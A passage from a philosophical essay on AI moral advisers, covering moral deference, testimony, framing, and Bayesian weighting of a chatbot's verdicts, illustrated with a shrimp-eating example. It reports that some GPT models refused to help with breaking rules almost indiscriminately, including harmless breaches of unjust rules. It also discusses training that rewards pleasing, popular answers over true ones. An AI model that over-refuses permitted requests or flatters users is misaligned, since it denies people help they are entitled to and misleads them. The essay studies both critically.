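These advisers mostly work from the user's own values, from survey answers or from principles that philosophers have already written down. The philosopher David Enoch has proposed a more adventurous role for AI, which is to generate moral hypotheses that people hadn't considered. People would then examine these hypotheses by ordinary moral argument, without treating the AI as an authority. Enoch uses veganism as his example.

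Suppose nobody in a society has questioned the use of animals. Its writings contain the principle that it is wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons, which people apply to one another and to their dogs. An AI system trained on those writings extends the principle to pigs and cows, and proposes that people give up meat, milk and leather. Most readers think this is absurd. Then some of them ask why pain should matter in a dog but not in a pig, whether farmers could avoid causing it, and what would happen to herders who have nothing else to live on. If these readers become vegans, it is because the answers convinced them, not because the system proposed it.

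The sentence "it is wrong to use animals" could be a verdict or a hypothesis. It is a hypothesis if people treat the fact that the system proposed it as a reason to investigate it, not as a reason to believe it. These two reasons are hard to separate completely. People have reason to investigate the system's proposals ahead of random sentences only if its proposals hold up more often, and in that case the fact that the system proposed a claim is already slight evidence for it. Enoch's condition is still workable, because the arguments will usually outweigh this evidence and people can disregard it.

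His proposal fits well with the argument that moral advisers should inspire rather than command. A person can only obey or ignore a command, and obeying a mistaken one puts the mistake into practice. An idea that makes her think can help even if it is false, as Rahij's joke helped Sonja when it sent her back to her statistics. Mistakes therefore do less harm when an adviser inspires, which matters in a field where people disagree about how to measure accuracy. Such an adviser also leaves people to practise their own judgement. The argument is weaker when there is no time to think. At 3 a.m. the surgeon needs something he can use within minutes, and a patient could lose the kidney while he considers a new theory of fairness.

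### Who chooses the considerations

An AI adviser can lead people to a verdict without stating one, by choosing which considerations to present. Suppose Flora is ordering at a restaurant and has time to hear perhaps three. If the assistant mentions the carbon footprint of the salmon, the cruelty of factory-farmed chicken and the local origin of the beef, she will probably order the beef. If it mentions the methane from cattle instead of the beef's local origin, she may order the quinoa.

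O'Neill and colleagues note that any system has to present information in some order and format, and that both affect how people reason. Because designers and companies make many such choices where the user can't see them, O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever confirm that an assistant serves her values and not someone else's.

Designers can also steer people deliberately. Lara discusses *nudges*, features of a setting that influence people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing the incentives, such as apples placed where cafeteria customers will notice them. He accepts nudges that make people more reflective, such as a suggestion to pause before deciding, but objects to those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a designer's moral views, because they bypass reasoning. AI could make such nudges much stronger by learning from a user's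 past behaviour and constantly adjusting what she sees, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudging.

This criticism also applies to the Socratic assistant. Lara and Deckers suggest giving it a personality like the user's and language that suits her emotional state, so that she trusts it more. But she has no reason to take a moral argument more seriously because the assistant making it has a temperament like hers.

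Friends, priests and newspapers also choose what to mention, so nobody deliberates free of other people's selections. There are ways to limit the influence of any one selection. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose measuring how the order and wording of cases affect people's judgements, then predicting what people would judge after seeing both versions. Flora's assistant could shuffle its list, or she could compare lists from rival companies. Comparing lists helps only to the extent that the systems differ, and Kim and Ahn warn that models trained on overlapping text may share biases.

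### More arguments than anyone can assess

An LLM can write arguments faster than people can read them. The philosopher Patrick Lin raises this problem in the comments on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He compares AI-assisted discussion to a Gish gallop, in which a debater produces weak arguments faster than anyone can answer them. Lin thinks busy readers can reasonably protect themselves by ignoring anything written with AI.

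In the same discussion, Kenny Easwaran relays an anecdote from someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. If one in a hundred moral arguments were also worth reading, and each took an hour to judge, a reader would need 100 hours to find each good one. A filter that removed 90% of all the arguments but only 10% of the good ones would reduce this to about 11 hours.

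Mathematicians can automate part of the filtering because software can check a formal proof, but no software can do this for a moral argument. Another LLM could score the arguments, as the models in Kim and Ahn's system do, but whoever built that LLM would then influence which considerations people see. Filtering this way would leave people with fewer arguments to judge but make them easier to steer. Flora faces the same trade-off on a small scale when she asks for only the three strongest points.

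### Whether AI-written philosophy deserves attention

In the summer of 2026, philosophers argued about a version of this problem in their own profession. Eric Schwitzgebel, whose argument started the discussion on Daily Nous, thinks philosophy journals should reject AI-written papers. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But he argues that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about which arguments are worth their attention. If an expert chose the words, that is some evidence. An expert's approval of an LLM's draft is weaker evidence, because it is easier to agree uncritically with a text than to write one. Schwitzgebel does not oppose all use of LLMs in philosophical writing.

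Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter disagreed, because papers vary greatly in quality even in top journals, and the author has usually thought about the topic much longer than the reviewers.

Matthew Braham compared philosophy with mathematics. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, his colleagues began checking it, and Braham asked why philosophers should behave differently. Lin answered that people usually cannot verify a philosophical claim. Braham replied that they sometimes can, as with Kant's claim that his formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent. Both are partly right about moral arguments, since anyone can check whether "it is wrong to use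 animals" follows from a set of premises, but no comparable procedure shows that the premises are true.

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) argues against the idea that philosophers' job is to accumulate truths. He points out that disputes such as the one between consequentialists and deontologists never end. In his view, philosophy is more like literature, so it matters whose voice and outlook a work expresses. He adds that value and obligation presuppose human feelings, which software lacks.

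One reader replied that Kaufman had picked only questions that are still open. Philosophers used to argue about whether matter consists of atoms, and the rejection of chattel slavery looks like permanent progress in ethics. Kaufman doubted that philosophers deserve the credit for that progress, and warned that a moral consensus can flip. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophers accumulate results, such as which objections a theory faces, even if they never agree on the truth. AI should be very good at finding such results, because much of the work is trying different combinations of claims and objections.

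Even if Kaufman is right about philosophy as literature, that gives Flora no reason to ignore an AI's argument about salmon. She wants to know what she should eat, and she can judge the argument even if it lacks a distinctive voice. His point about feelings matters more when an AI presents someone's point of view. A system that has never been in pain can draw on what people have written about pain, but it may be poor at noticing what they left out.

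Other philosophers have tried to set conditions for accepting such work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) proposes that authors disclose how they used AI and include samples of their prompts, and that reviewers concentrate on verification. Some think journals should seriously consider any excellent paper by an AI, because journals exist mainly to spread excellent papers. Brian Earp, who edits *JME Practical Bioethics*, wrote in a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that he was preparing a special issue on doing ethics with AI. He wants contributors to debate when, if ever, a journal should publish largely AI-generated work.

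### Ideas that sound wrong at first

Even a reader with plenty of time has to decide which ideas to pursue, and she may keep only those that already sound plausible. A slave owner who asked a machine for ten new moral ideas might keep the one about shorter working days and delete the one about abolition. O'Neill and colleagues describe an assistant that argues from premises the user accepts, or would probably accept if she considered them. This is a sensible way to reason with someone, but it could confine her to conclusions close to her existing views. They worry that a person who deliberates with an assistant might change less over time than she would have without it.

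But people can change their minds about what is plausible. Premises that each seem obvious may lead to a conclusion that seems absurd, and someone who sees this has to reject a premise or accept the conclusion. The shrimp eater changed her mind this way when new evidence gave her reason to apply her own principle about pain to shrimp.

Someone who thinks that an invertebrate's pain does not matter has no such principle to apply to the evidence. The system can ask why she cares about the pain of mice, but she may answer that mice are different and see no need to explain why. The system may then have nothing more to offer that she would recognise as a reason. She could still change her mind by taking the system's word for it. Enoch has defended moral deference, but under his proposal the system's word would not count.

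## Accepting a moral judgement on a machine's word

Someone who sees no reason to care about an invertebrate's pain could still come to believe, on an AI system's word, that eating shrimp is wrong. Many philosophers would find this troubling. They would also object if she took the word of a wise and honest friend, though they don't object when she relies on a friend for facts about physics.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, compares deferring to someone about a tip with deferring about a war. A diner who could calculate the tip herself may let her companion do it and accept the result. But if she asks him whether a war is unjust and adopts his answer, people think she should at least have tried to reason it through first. Fileva concludes that moral deference needs a justification in each case, whereas deference about ordinary facts and science does not.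 She allows many exceptions, such as when the person is drunk or the stakes are high.

Some philosophers doubt that deference is a special problem in ethics. Sliwa, and separately Groll and Decker, point out that something is also wrong with an adult who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 only because someone told her. Perhaps moral deference looks bad only when the person should already have known the answer. Fileva replies that people are just as uneasy about deference on hard moral questions, where nobody expects the answer to be obvious.

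Knutzen argues that the difference between relying on someone for a fact and for a moral judgement grows with time. A man may learn from a friend how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, and still cite that friend twenty years later. But if the friend also told him that it is wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction, and the friend's word is still his only reason after twenty years, he has failed to make the belief his own, even though it is as well supported as it ever was. Knutzen cares much less about how a moral belief starts. If someone wakes in the night with an unexplained conviction that eating meat is wrong and later finds good reasons for it, its origin hardly matters.

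Fileva argues that moral deference doesn't require certified experts, only people who are more reliable than we are, and that most of us know such people. This is a reply to the simpler objection that moral experts don't exist or that nobody can identify them. So the objections that follow are meant to hold even if the adviser is reliable.

### What the deferring person lacks

Sliwa tells a story about Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake but is wearing an expensive new suit. He can't decide what to do, so he phones a friend. The friend tells him to save the child, and he does. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, sets out the argument that many philosophers, including Hills, would use to explain what is wrong with Sam:

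1. A moral judgement or action has full moral worth only if the person understands why the judgement is true.
2. Testimony cannot supply that understanding.
3. So testimony cannot give a person what she needs to judge or act with full moral worth.

Moral worth is the credit someone deserves for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Sam acted because of what his friend told him, when the child's danger should have been reason enough. He may have to phone his friend again in a similar case, such as when an adult is drowning.

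Fileva rejects this explanation because people often rely on their own moral intuitions without understanding them. Most people judge some versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save several lives, differently from others. Philosophers still struggle to say why, but few think it improper to rely on those intuitions. Knutzen objects that if deference is bad because it deprives people of the chance to understand, then people with little chance of understanding lose little by deferring. On that view, people should defer more readily about torture than about lying to a colleague, and those without much education should defer more than philosophers. Knutzen thinks a reason for moral independence should be more democratic.

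Howell objects that taking someone's word may lead a person to the right act but is a poor way to become virtuous. Enoch, who defends deference, suggests that people also expect moral judgements to come with suitable feelings. A woman who takes the verdict about shrimp on trust may be upset to hear that her dinner was wrong, yet feel nothing about the animals' pain. Fileva replies that a person can properly judge a distant calamity to be terrible without being distraught. She adds that a way of forming beliefs can be less than ideal without being inappropriate.

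Another objection is that someone who defers to a machine's moral judgement gives up her autonomy. But she still chooses whom to trust. If autonomy requires her to do the reasoning herself, she also gives it up when she trusts a physicist or a hunch she can't explain.

Fileva's replies rely heavily on this comparison with hunches. The comparison shows that the objections don't explain why people single out deference, but it doesn't show that understanding, feeling or autonomy is unimportant. Someone who has only the verdict about shrimp, for example, still can't work out what to think about mussels. A defender of Hills could say that unexplained hunches are second best too, and Fileva allows that perhaps we all ought to distrust them more.

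### Testimony that completes a thought

Boyd attacks the second step of the argument from understanding. In his example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures for pleasure, and orders cuttlefish. His sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat cuttlefish because they are really smart. Her remark fits with the reasons he already had, so he now understands why he shouldn't eat his dinner. Boyd calls such testimony *cooperative*, because the listener's own earlier thinking supplies a significant share of the reasoning. In *predominantly deferential* testimony, such as the advice to Sam, the speaker supplies nearly all of it. Boyd thinks that only the deferential kind may be objectionable, and that the two kinds differ in degree.

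Boyd argues that Audrey made a moral claim and fitted it to what her brother Sascha already believed. He is answering the possible objection that she merely supplied a fact about cuttlefish and that Sascha drew the moral conclusion himself. He also argues that cooperative testimony does more than prompt the listener to think. In another of his examples, a girl knows why it is wrong to hit her sister, and her mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong. Boyd says that if the girl stopped trusting her mother, she would lose her understanding of why she shouldn't hit him.

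That seems wrong if the girl can see that her brother is crying. The better she understands why hitting him is wrong, the less her belief depends on her mother. Boyd's distinction is still useful, because much of what people learn from others falls between a bare verdict and an argument they could have found alone. A chatbot's reply about shrimp is cooperative for a woman who already thinks it wrong to cause serious pain for a small pleasure. A woman who thinks only mammals' pain counts would have to defer, because the same reply could build on little that she already believes.

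### The shared work of settling moral norms

Fileva thinks the other explanations fail because they focus on individual believers. In her view, modern Western societies treat morality as something everyone helps to govern. Each competent adult has a duty to use her own moral judgement, including intuitions she can't defend, because the group is more likely to find the truth if it consults everyone. By contrast, people leave physics to specialists because nobody thinks physicists would learn more about electrons by asking the whole population.

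This explains why "I believe the war is just because Beth told me" is an unsatisfying answer. Fileva accepts that communities which give moral authority to a holy book, to elders or to a pope may see nothing wrong with it. She still prefers a practice that discourages deference, for two reasons. Expecting adults to defer may damage their dignity, as it did for the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's wisdom and cannot even say that he made his own mistakes. An authority may also be selfish, or not wise enough to take every point of view into account.

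Knutzen describes similar problems with deference. If Tammy is a vegetarian because Sam told her that eating meat is wrong, she can tell others that Sam is thoughtful, but she can't explain why eating meat is wrong. She could look for reasons afterwards, but her belief would not be based on them. People who defer also don't help a group find mistakes in its norms, and a false belief can spread quickly among them. Knutzen adds that morality is binding on everyone and that people punish those who break its rules. He imagines a society that ostracises anyone who fails to hop on one foot at the bus stop. Its members would live under a harsh rule without knowing the reason for it, and a person who defers about morality puts herself in a similar position.

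Even so, a single act of deference does little harm. If one diner accepts an LLM's moral judgement about eating shrimp, the community loses one opinion on one topic. The loss is greater if she does the same with every moral question, or if millions of people ask the same system.

### What it can cost to refuse advice

The case for deference starts with the people a mistaken judgement would harm. In "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014), which Knutzen discusses at length, Enoch says that when Israel goes to war, he gets swept up in nationalist fervour and regrets it some weeks later. His colleague Alon is far more likely to take the sober view from the start. Enoch argues that when a new conflict begins, he should form his opinion on Alon's word, especially if he has to vote.

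Suppose, using invented numbers, that Enoch's first judgement of such conflicts is wrong 30% of the time and Alon's is wrong 10% of the time. If Enoch insists on making up his own mind instead of deferring to Alon, he triples his chance of voting for the wrong policy. He gets the satisfaction of having thought for himself, while the risk falls largely on people in the war zone. Given that risk to others, Hills's concern for understanding seems self-indulgent.

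Enoch's example also suggests one way to recognise a reliable moral adviser. He can compare Alon's first reactions with the opinions he himself reaches after weeks of reflection, so he doesn't need an agreed list of right answers. The shrimp eater could keep a similar record of an LLM's verdicts. It would show how often they match the views she later reaches on reflection, but it could not reveal any mistake that she and the LLM share.

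Knutzen accepts that it would be reckless to refuse better advice about whether to end a comatose patient's life support. But if people had to defer whenever doing so reduced the risk of error, they would have to defer to anyone even slightly more likely to be right. Parents don't have to hand over their children to a couple who would raise them a little better, and Knutzen thinks people may likewise exercise their own moral judgement at some risk of error. He thinks a person is clearly required to defer only when she has to act, the stakes are substantial, and she reasonably believes someone else is better placed to judge.

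The analogy with parents is weaker than it looks. A child usually benefits from growing up with her own parents, even if they are imperfect, but the victim of a bad moral judgement doesn't benefit from the judge's practice in thinking for herself. Knutzen's better point is that people can often postpone the decision. Someone ordering dinner, for example, doesn't need a final opinion about eating shrimp.

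### An adviser without a life

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that it matters a great deal whether a moral adviser is a machine. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

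Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow and foolish. Nobody would say that of a man who used an app to work out the cost of his mortgage or followed a good mechanic's advice about his engine, because anyone competent could solve those problems for him. But Adam's problem is his own to solve, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, however good the app was.

Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, says the most valuable moral advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. The adviser's life gives weight to her words, and people judge from her face and voice whether she means them. That is why a sentence can be profound when a moral exemplar says it and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, face or voice, so nobody can tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow concludes that its advice can be worth no more than a book's. He thinks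 a machine can still give theoretical help, such as explaining expected utility, because such help is equally good whatever its source.

The ethicist Nikolaj Møller replies to Sparrow in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Møller argues that readers often judge an author to be wise from her writing alone, and that a paralysed veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice could give good advice from his experience. People also take advice from a stranger when a friend who trusts that stranger passes on their question. Møller then imagines Henry, a shy man with a stutter who judges Christian moral questions superbly. Henry has no moral authority in his community, but anyone who learns from his family how well he judges has reason to follow his advice.

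The examples of the author and the veteran show that a reader can do without a face and a natural voice, but both advisers have life experience. Suppose the shrimp eater reads a moving letter from a stranger who farmed shrimp for thirty years and quit because he thought it was wrong. Then she learns that an LLM invented him. What he reported seeing is no longer evidence, and she can no longer be impressed by what he gave up for his conviction. Any argument in the letter about pain is as good as before. Sparrow is therefore right about advice that relies on experience, because an LLM can imitate experience but not have it.

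Henry is a harder case for Sparrow. If Henry deserves trust because he judges well, a life like his may matter only as a common way to acquire good judgement. Møller suggests looking for two credentials: relevant moral experience, and freedom from influences that distort judgement. He thought that no AI application judged better than an average adult. An LLM has no experience of its own but, unlike the woman who is asking, it has no appetite for shrimp that could distort its judgement. Its training may have given it other biases that are harder to spot.

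### Who answers for the verdict

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's outputs can't justify a belief unless a person takes responsibility for them. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in which asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defending the claim and behaving as if it were true. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab his favourite toy and run, doesn't really mean it. Most philosophers agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If that is right, Sparrow and Flenady argue, machines can't be responsible for claims either, so they don't assert anything. Their outputs are therefore worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them, a problem the paper calls the testimony gap.

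Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener who has checked the parrot can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't told her so. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. The person who vouches for a system usually needs some way to tell whether it is working properly. She need not know how it works. It may be enough that someone with sound judgement has watched it perform reliably over time. But if its output turns out to be wrong, she can't escape responsibility by saying she relied on the machine.

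The company that made the chatbot could vouch for its verdict on shrimp. So could the shrimp eater, since Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person may form beliefs from a machine's outputs if she accepts responsibility for doing so. Finding somebody to vouch is therefore easier than finding somebody with good grounds for it. The system was right about her taxes and her daughter's rash, but that is little evidence that it is right about ethics. The argument is stronger when she talks to other people, because if she tells a friend that eating shrimp is wrong, she can't leave the LLM to defend the claim.

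Richter (2026) similarly concludes in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that AI can help people gather information and correct for bias, but that people should not easily defer to systems that cannot bear responsibility. He adds that users may not know which moral assumptions lie behind the advice. He cites a finding by Pfeffer and colleagues that recent versions of ChatGPT mostly give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, favouring whatever produces the most good overall. Someone who trusts such a system may think she is getting neutral advice when she is deferring to a disputed moral theory.

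### Indifference to truth

Another argument against deference is based on how companies train LLMs. Training rewards likely text and highly rated answers, even when they are false. Unlike an honest adviser, who tries to say what is true, an LLM is therefore indifferent to truth, so nobody should believe a moral claim on its word. A reader can still judge the reasons it gives on their merits, as she would those in an unsigned pamphlet.

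The first half of this argument needs a further premise, because a thermometer is also indifferent to the truth about the temperature. People trust it because its reading changes when the temperature does. Developers can train an LLM's arithmetic answers to track the truth in a similar way, because they can check the answers and reward the correct ones. They have no such check on disputed moral questions, and training that rewards approval may simply teach the system to produce popular answers. If so, the argument works. People who care about the truth also offer a safeguard that thermometers don't, because a friend who later realises that his moral judgement was wrong will probably tell you.

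The second half is mostly right. But if training favours answers that people find convincing, then being convinced by an argument is weaker evidence than usual that it is good. The shrimp eater can still weigh the LLM's arguments, but she should be as careful as she would be with a very persuasive salesman.

### Partial deference, and acting without belief

She doesn't have to choose between believing the verdict outright and ignoring it. She could let it count for something alongside the evidence of pain. None of these philosophers discusses her case, but their positions seem to have the following implications:

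| Position | Believing the bare verdict | Giving it some weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding or virtue matters most | Rarely appropriate | Yes, if she also tries to see the reasons |
| Everyone should help to settle moral norms | Only with a special reason | Yes, if she still uses her own judgement |
| It is reckless to refuse better advice | Yes, if the system is more reliable than she is | Yes, on the same condition |
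| Moderate view (Knutzen) | Only if she must act, the stakes are high and the system judges better | Yes, as encouragement to keep thinking |
| Testimony can be cooperative | Possibly objectionable | Yes, where it connects with reasons she already has |
| Moral authority comes from a life | No | No more than she would give a book |
| Someone must take responsibility | Only if a person with good grounds vouches for it | Yes, on the same condition |
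| LLMs are indifferent to truth | No, unless its verdicts track the truth anyway | No, with the same exception |

Most of these positions allow partial deference under some condition, and several of the conditions concern the system's reliability. How much a verdict should change her view is therefore a separate calculation.

She can also act on the verdict without believing it. Fileva gives the example of the soldiers Williams and Bates in Shakespeare's *Henry V*, who fight for the king but decline to judge whether his war is just. Fileva thinks they fall short, because they should have made a judgement and objected if they found the war unjust. The shrimp eater can do better by ordering something else while she keeps thinking. This also gives her most of what Enoch argues for. If the verdict is true, she has stopped taking part in the wrong, and if it is false, she has missed a few meals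 she would have enjoyed.

Such caution works only when one option is fairly safe. Adam has no safe option, because his father will probably die if the doctors stop, and three other people may die if they don't. A shrimp farmer deciding whether to close his business may not have one either, since his family and workers depend on it. Bates believes that if the king's cause is wrong, the soldiers' obedience clears them of the crime. Sparrow would not accept that obeying an app clears Adam or the farmer of blame.

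## How much weight a machine's moral verdict deserves

The shrimp eater can treat the system's verdict as evidence, much like a medical test result. Its strength depends on how likely the system was to answer "wrong" if eating shrimp is wrong, compared with if eating shrimp is permissible. Bayes' theorem, which gave the odds on the robots' claim about sofas, turns this comparison into a new level of confidence. The numbers in her case are again invented.

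### From 30% to 79%

Suppose she has weighed every argument she knows and is 70% confident that eating shrimp is permissible. That leaves 30% for "wrong". She consults an adviser that gets such questions right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and its verdict is "wrong". This could have come about in two ways:

- Eating shrimp is wrong and the adviser is right: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
- Eating shrimp is permissible and the adviser is mistaken: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07

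Her new confidence is the first figure as a share of both:

P(wrong | verdict) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

An adviser that is right only 60% of the time moves her much less:

P(wrong | verdict) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

She would still think that eating shrimp is probably fine.

In practice she won't know how reliable the adviser is. Say she thinks it equally likely that it is 90% reliable or no better than a coin toss. On average, she then expects it to be right 70% of the time:

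P(wrong | verdict) = (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.50

The verdict should also lower her confidence that the adviser is good, from 50% to about 40%. Given what she believed about shrimp, a good adviser had a 34% chance of answering "wrong" (the sum of the 0.27 and 0.07 above), while a coin toss had a 50% chance. It is reasonable to trust a source less when it contradicts what you believe, but someone who starts out nearly certain will learn very little this way. If she had been 99% confident that eating shrimp was permissible, the same verdict would have raised her confidence that it was wrong only from 1% to about 2%.

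A single reliability figure also hides which mistakes an adviser makes. Imagine a preachy system that answers "wrong" for 95% of wrong acts and for 60% of permissible ones. Its verdict takes her from 30% to only about 40%. Now imagine a system whose training favoured pleasing answers, so that it answers "wrong" for 30% of wrong acts and 2% of permissible ones. It misses most wrongdoing, but if it condemns her dinner she should go up to about 87%. (This assumes that it had no sign she wanted to hear it, such as a remark about volunteering at an animal shelter.)

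A moral verdict deserves no weight if the system would give it whatever the facts were. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes how his lab asked LLMs for help with getting around rules. In some cases the rule was unjust or absurd and breaking it would have harmed nobody, and in others a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. A GPT model's refusal was therefore almost no evidence that breaking the rule was wrong.

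She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Perhaps the adviser is usually right about animals because it knows more biology than she does. Once she has taken into account what it told her about shrimp nerves, its verdict gives her less additional evidence.

### When advisers agree

Suppose a second adviser, also 90% reliable, gives the same verdict. If its mistakes are independent of the first adviser's, both will be right 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time and both mistaken 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. So

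P(wrong | both verdicts) = (0.30 × 0.81) / (0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.243 / 0.250 ≈ 0.97

If the second adviser is a copy of the first, it was bound to agree, and she should stay at 79%. Most real pairs will be somewhere in between:

| The second adviser | Both right | Both mistaken | Her confidence in "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes independent mistakes | 81% | 1% | 97% |
| Is mistaken on half the questions the first gets wrong | 85% | 5% | 88% |
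| Is a copy of the first | 90% | 10% | 79% |

Asking the same chatbot again tomorrow, or asking a friend who got her opinion from it, adds little independent evidence. An LLM from another company is more independent, but tests on non-moral questions suggest it is less independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, and that more accurate models did so more often.

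In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, the majority answer of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the others too often outvoted it because they tended to make mistakes on the same questions.

Even unanimity can be hard to interpret. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions. On one question they all chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six others, 36 of them did. Some of this agreement came from errors in the test. When every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong, and if the question is factual, someone can check. If 37 models all condemned eating shrimp, it would be much harder to tell whether they shared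 a mistake or had identified a mistake that humans make.

### What move 37 had in its favour

The weight a machine's verdict deserves is easy to calculate once there is a figure for the machine's reliability, and Go programs have one. After AlphaGo played the puzzling move 37, Lee Sedol left the room and took 15 minutes to reply, according to Blay's *Some questions after move 37* (2016). The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, cites move 37 as one that nobody had shown the program. People stopped calling the move a mistake after Lee resigned the game.

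The win didn't prove that move 37 was good, since a player can win in spite of a bad move. In the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, a commenter who is not an expert player notes that stronger Go programs now rate the move as very good but not the best available. They also rate Lee's reply as the best one. People trust those ratings because the programs win, and thousands of wins show that a program is reliable enough to judge a single odd move.

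Ethics lacks the wins, and also the automatic checks that developers use when they train LLMs in mathematics. Developers can ask a second LLM to grade philosophical answers, but a mathematician who works in AI, commenting on Kaufman's post, believes that LLMs are about as good at judging informal writing as they are at producing it. If so, the LLM grading a strange moral verdict would have much the same weaknesses as the one that produced it.

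In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a proper benchmark for ethics, meaning a set of test cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Researchers have often used moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem as benchmarks, but philosophers invented those dilemmas to show where theories and intuitions conflict, so they have no agreed answers. A utilitarian would push one man off a footbridge to save five people and a Kantian would not, so a test that marks either answer correct favors one moral theory over the other.

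This rules out a score that everyone would accept, but there are still four obvious places to look for indirect evidence.

### Agreement with experts

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a professional ethicist. She rated how strongly each possible response to a case engaged four duties, including respect for autonomy and the duty not to do harm, and said which response was right. The program then derived a rule that explained all her judgements. As Schuster and Kilov point out in their paper on moral disagreement and AI value alignment, the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. Its verdicts were estimates of what one ethicist would say.

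Disagreement among experts limits how accurate they can be on average. If two ethicists give opposite answers to 30% of yes-or-no questions, and each question has one right answer, then one of them is wrong every time they differ. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so on average they are right at most 85% of the time. They could be much less accurate, because they may also share mistakes. A system that agrees with ethicists on shrimp has therefore shown that its view is professionally respectable, which has some value but doesn't establish how often the system is right.

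### Consistency

Inconsistency also limits reliability. If a system changes its verdict when someone swaps the order of the options, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. A system that does this on 20% of yes-or-no questions must be wrong at least 10% of the time, averaged over the two orders.

Early chatbots did badly on tests of moral reasoning. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* found that the scores of 2023 versions of ChatGPT on a standard questionnaire varied noticeably from one run to the next. Researchers have since given newer models harder tests. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, short descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's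 physical safety. The researchers paired every principle with every other, at six levels of severity and in both orders, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer.

This produced 60 sets of 21 choices. A model with a consistent ranking of wrongs should not judge a betrayal worse than an insult, an insult worse than a theft, and a theft worse than the betrayal. In 60% of the sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. When the researchers required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability in every pair, only 13% of the sets passed. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

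Swapping the order in which the two wrongs appeared changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons, or 87%. This figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because a different answer to one pair can be enough to change a ranking. But some changes were large. In one comparison, physical harm went from the worst wrong in Grok's ranking to second from the bottom.

Averaging hid all of this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models ranked physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the model's separate sets of answers. The shrimp eater asks one question in one wording, so she gets one of the separate answers, not the average.

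The models in this experiment had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and they might do better if they could. Human moral judgements also shift with the order of the cases. In a related test, Lazar's lab wrote seven versions of a statement, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last. A coherent model should choose the statement over an unrelated alternative more often as the reason gets stronger. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

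Even a perfect score would leave the main question open. A system that condemned everything except water would be admirably consistent.

### Settled cases and later endorsement

Testers could also ask about cases on which nearly everyone now agrees, such as slavery. A system that defended slavery could not be trusted on contested questions such as the moral status of shrimp, but condemning slavery would show very little, since the system's training text is full of people condemning it. A better test would be to train a model only on writing from before the abolition movement and see whether it still condemned slavery. Even this test could be run on only a few cases, because history contains few moral changes that almost everyone now accepts.

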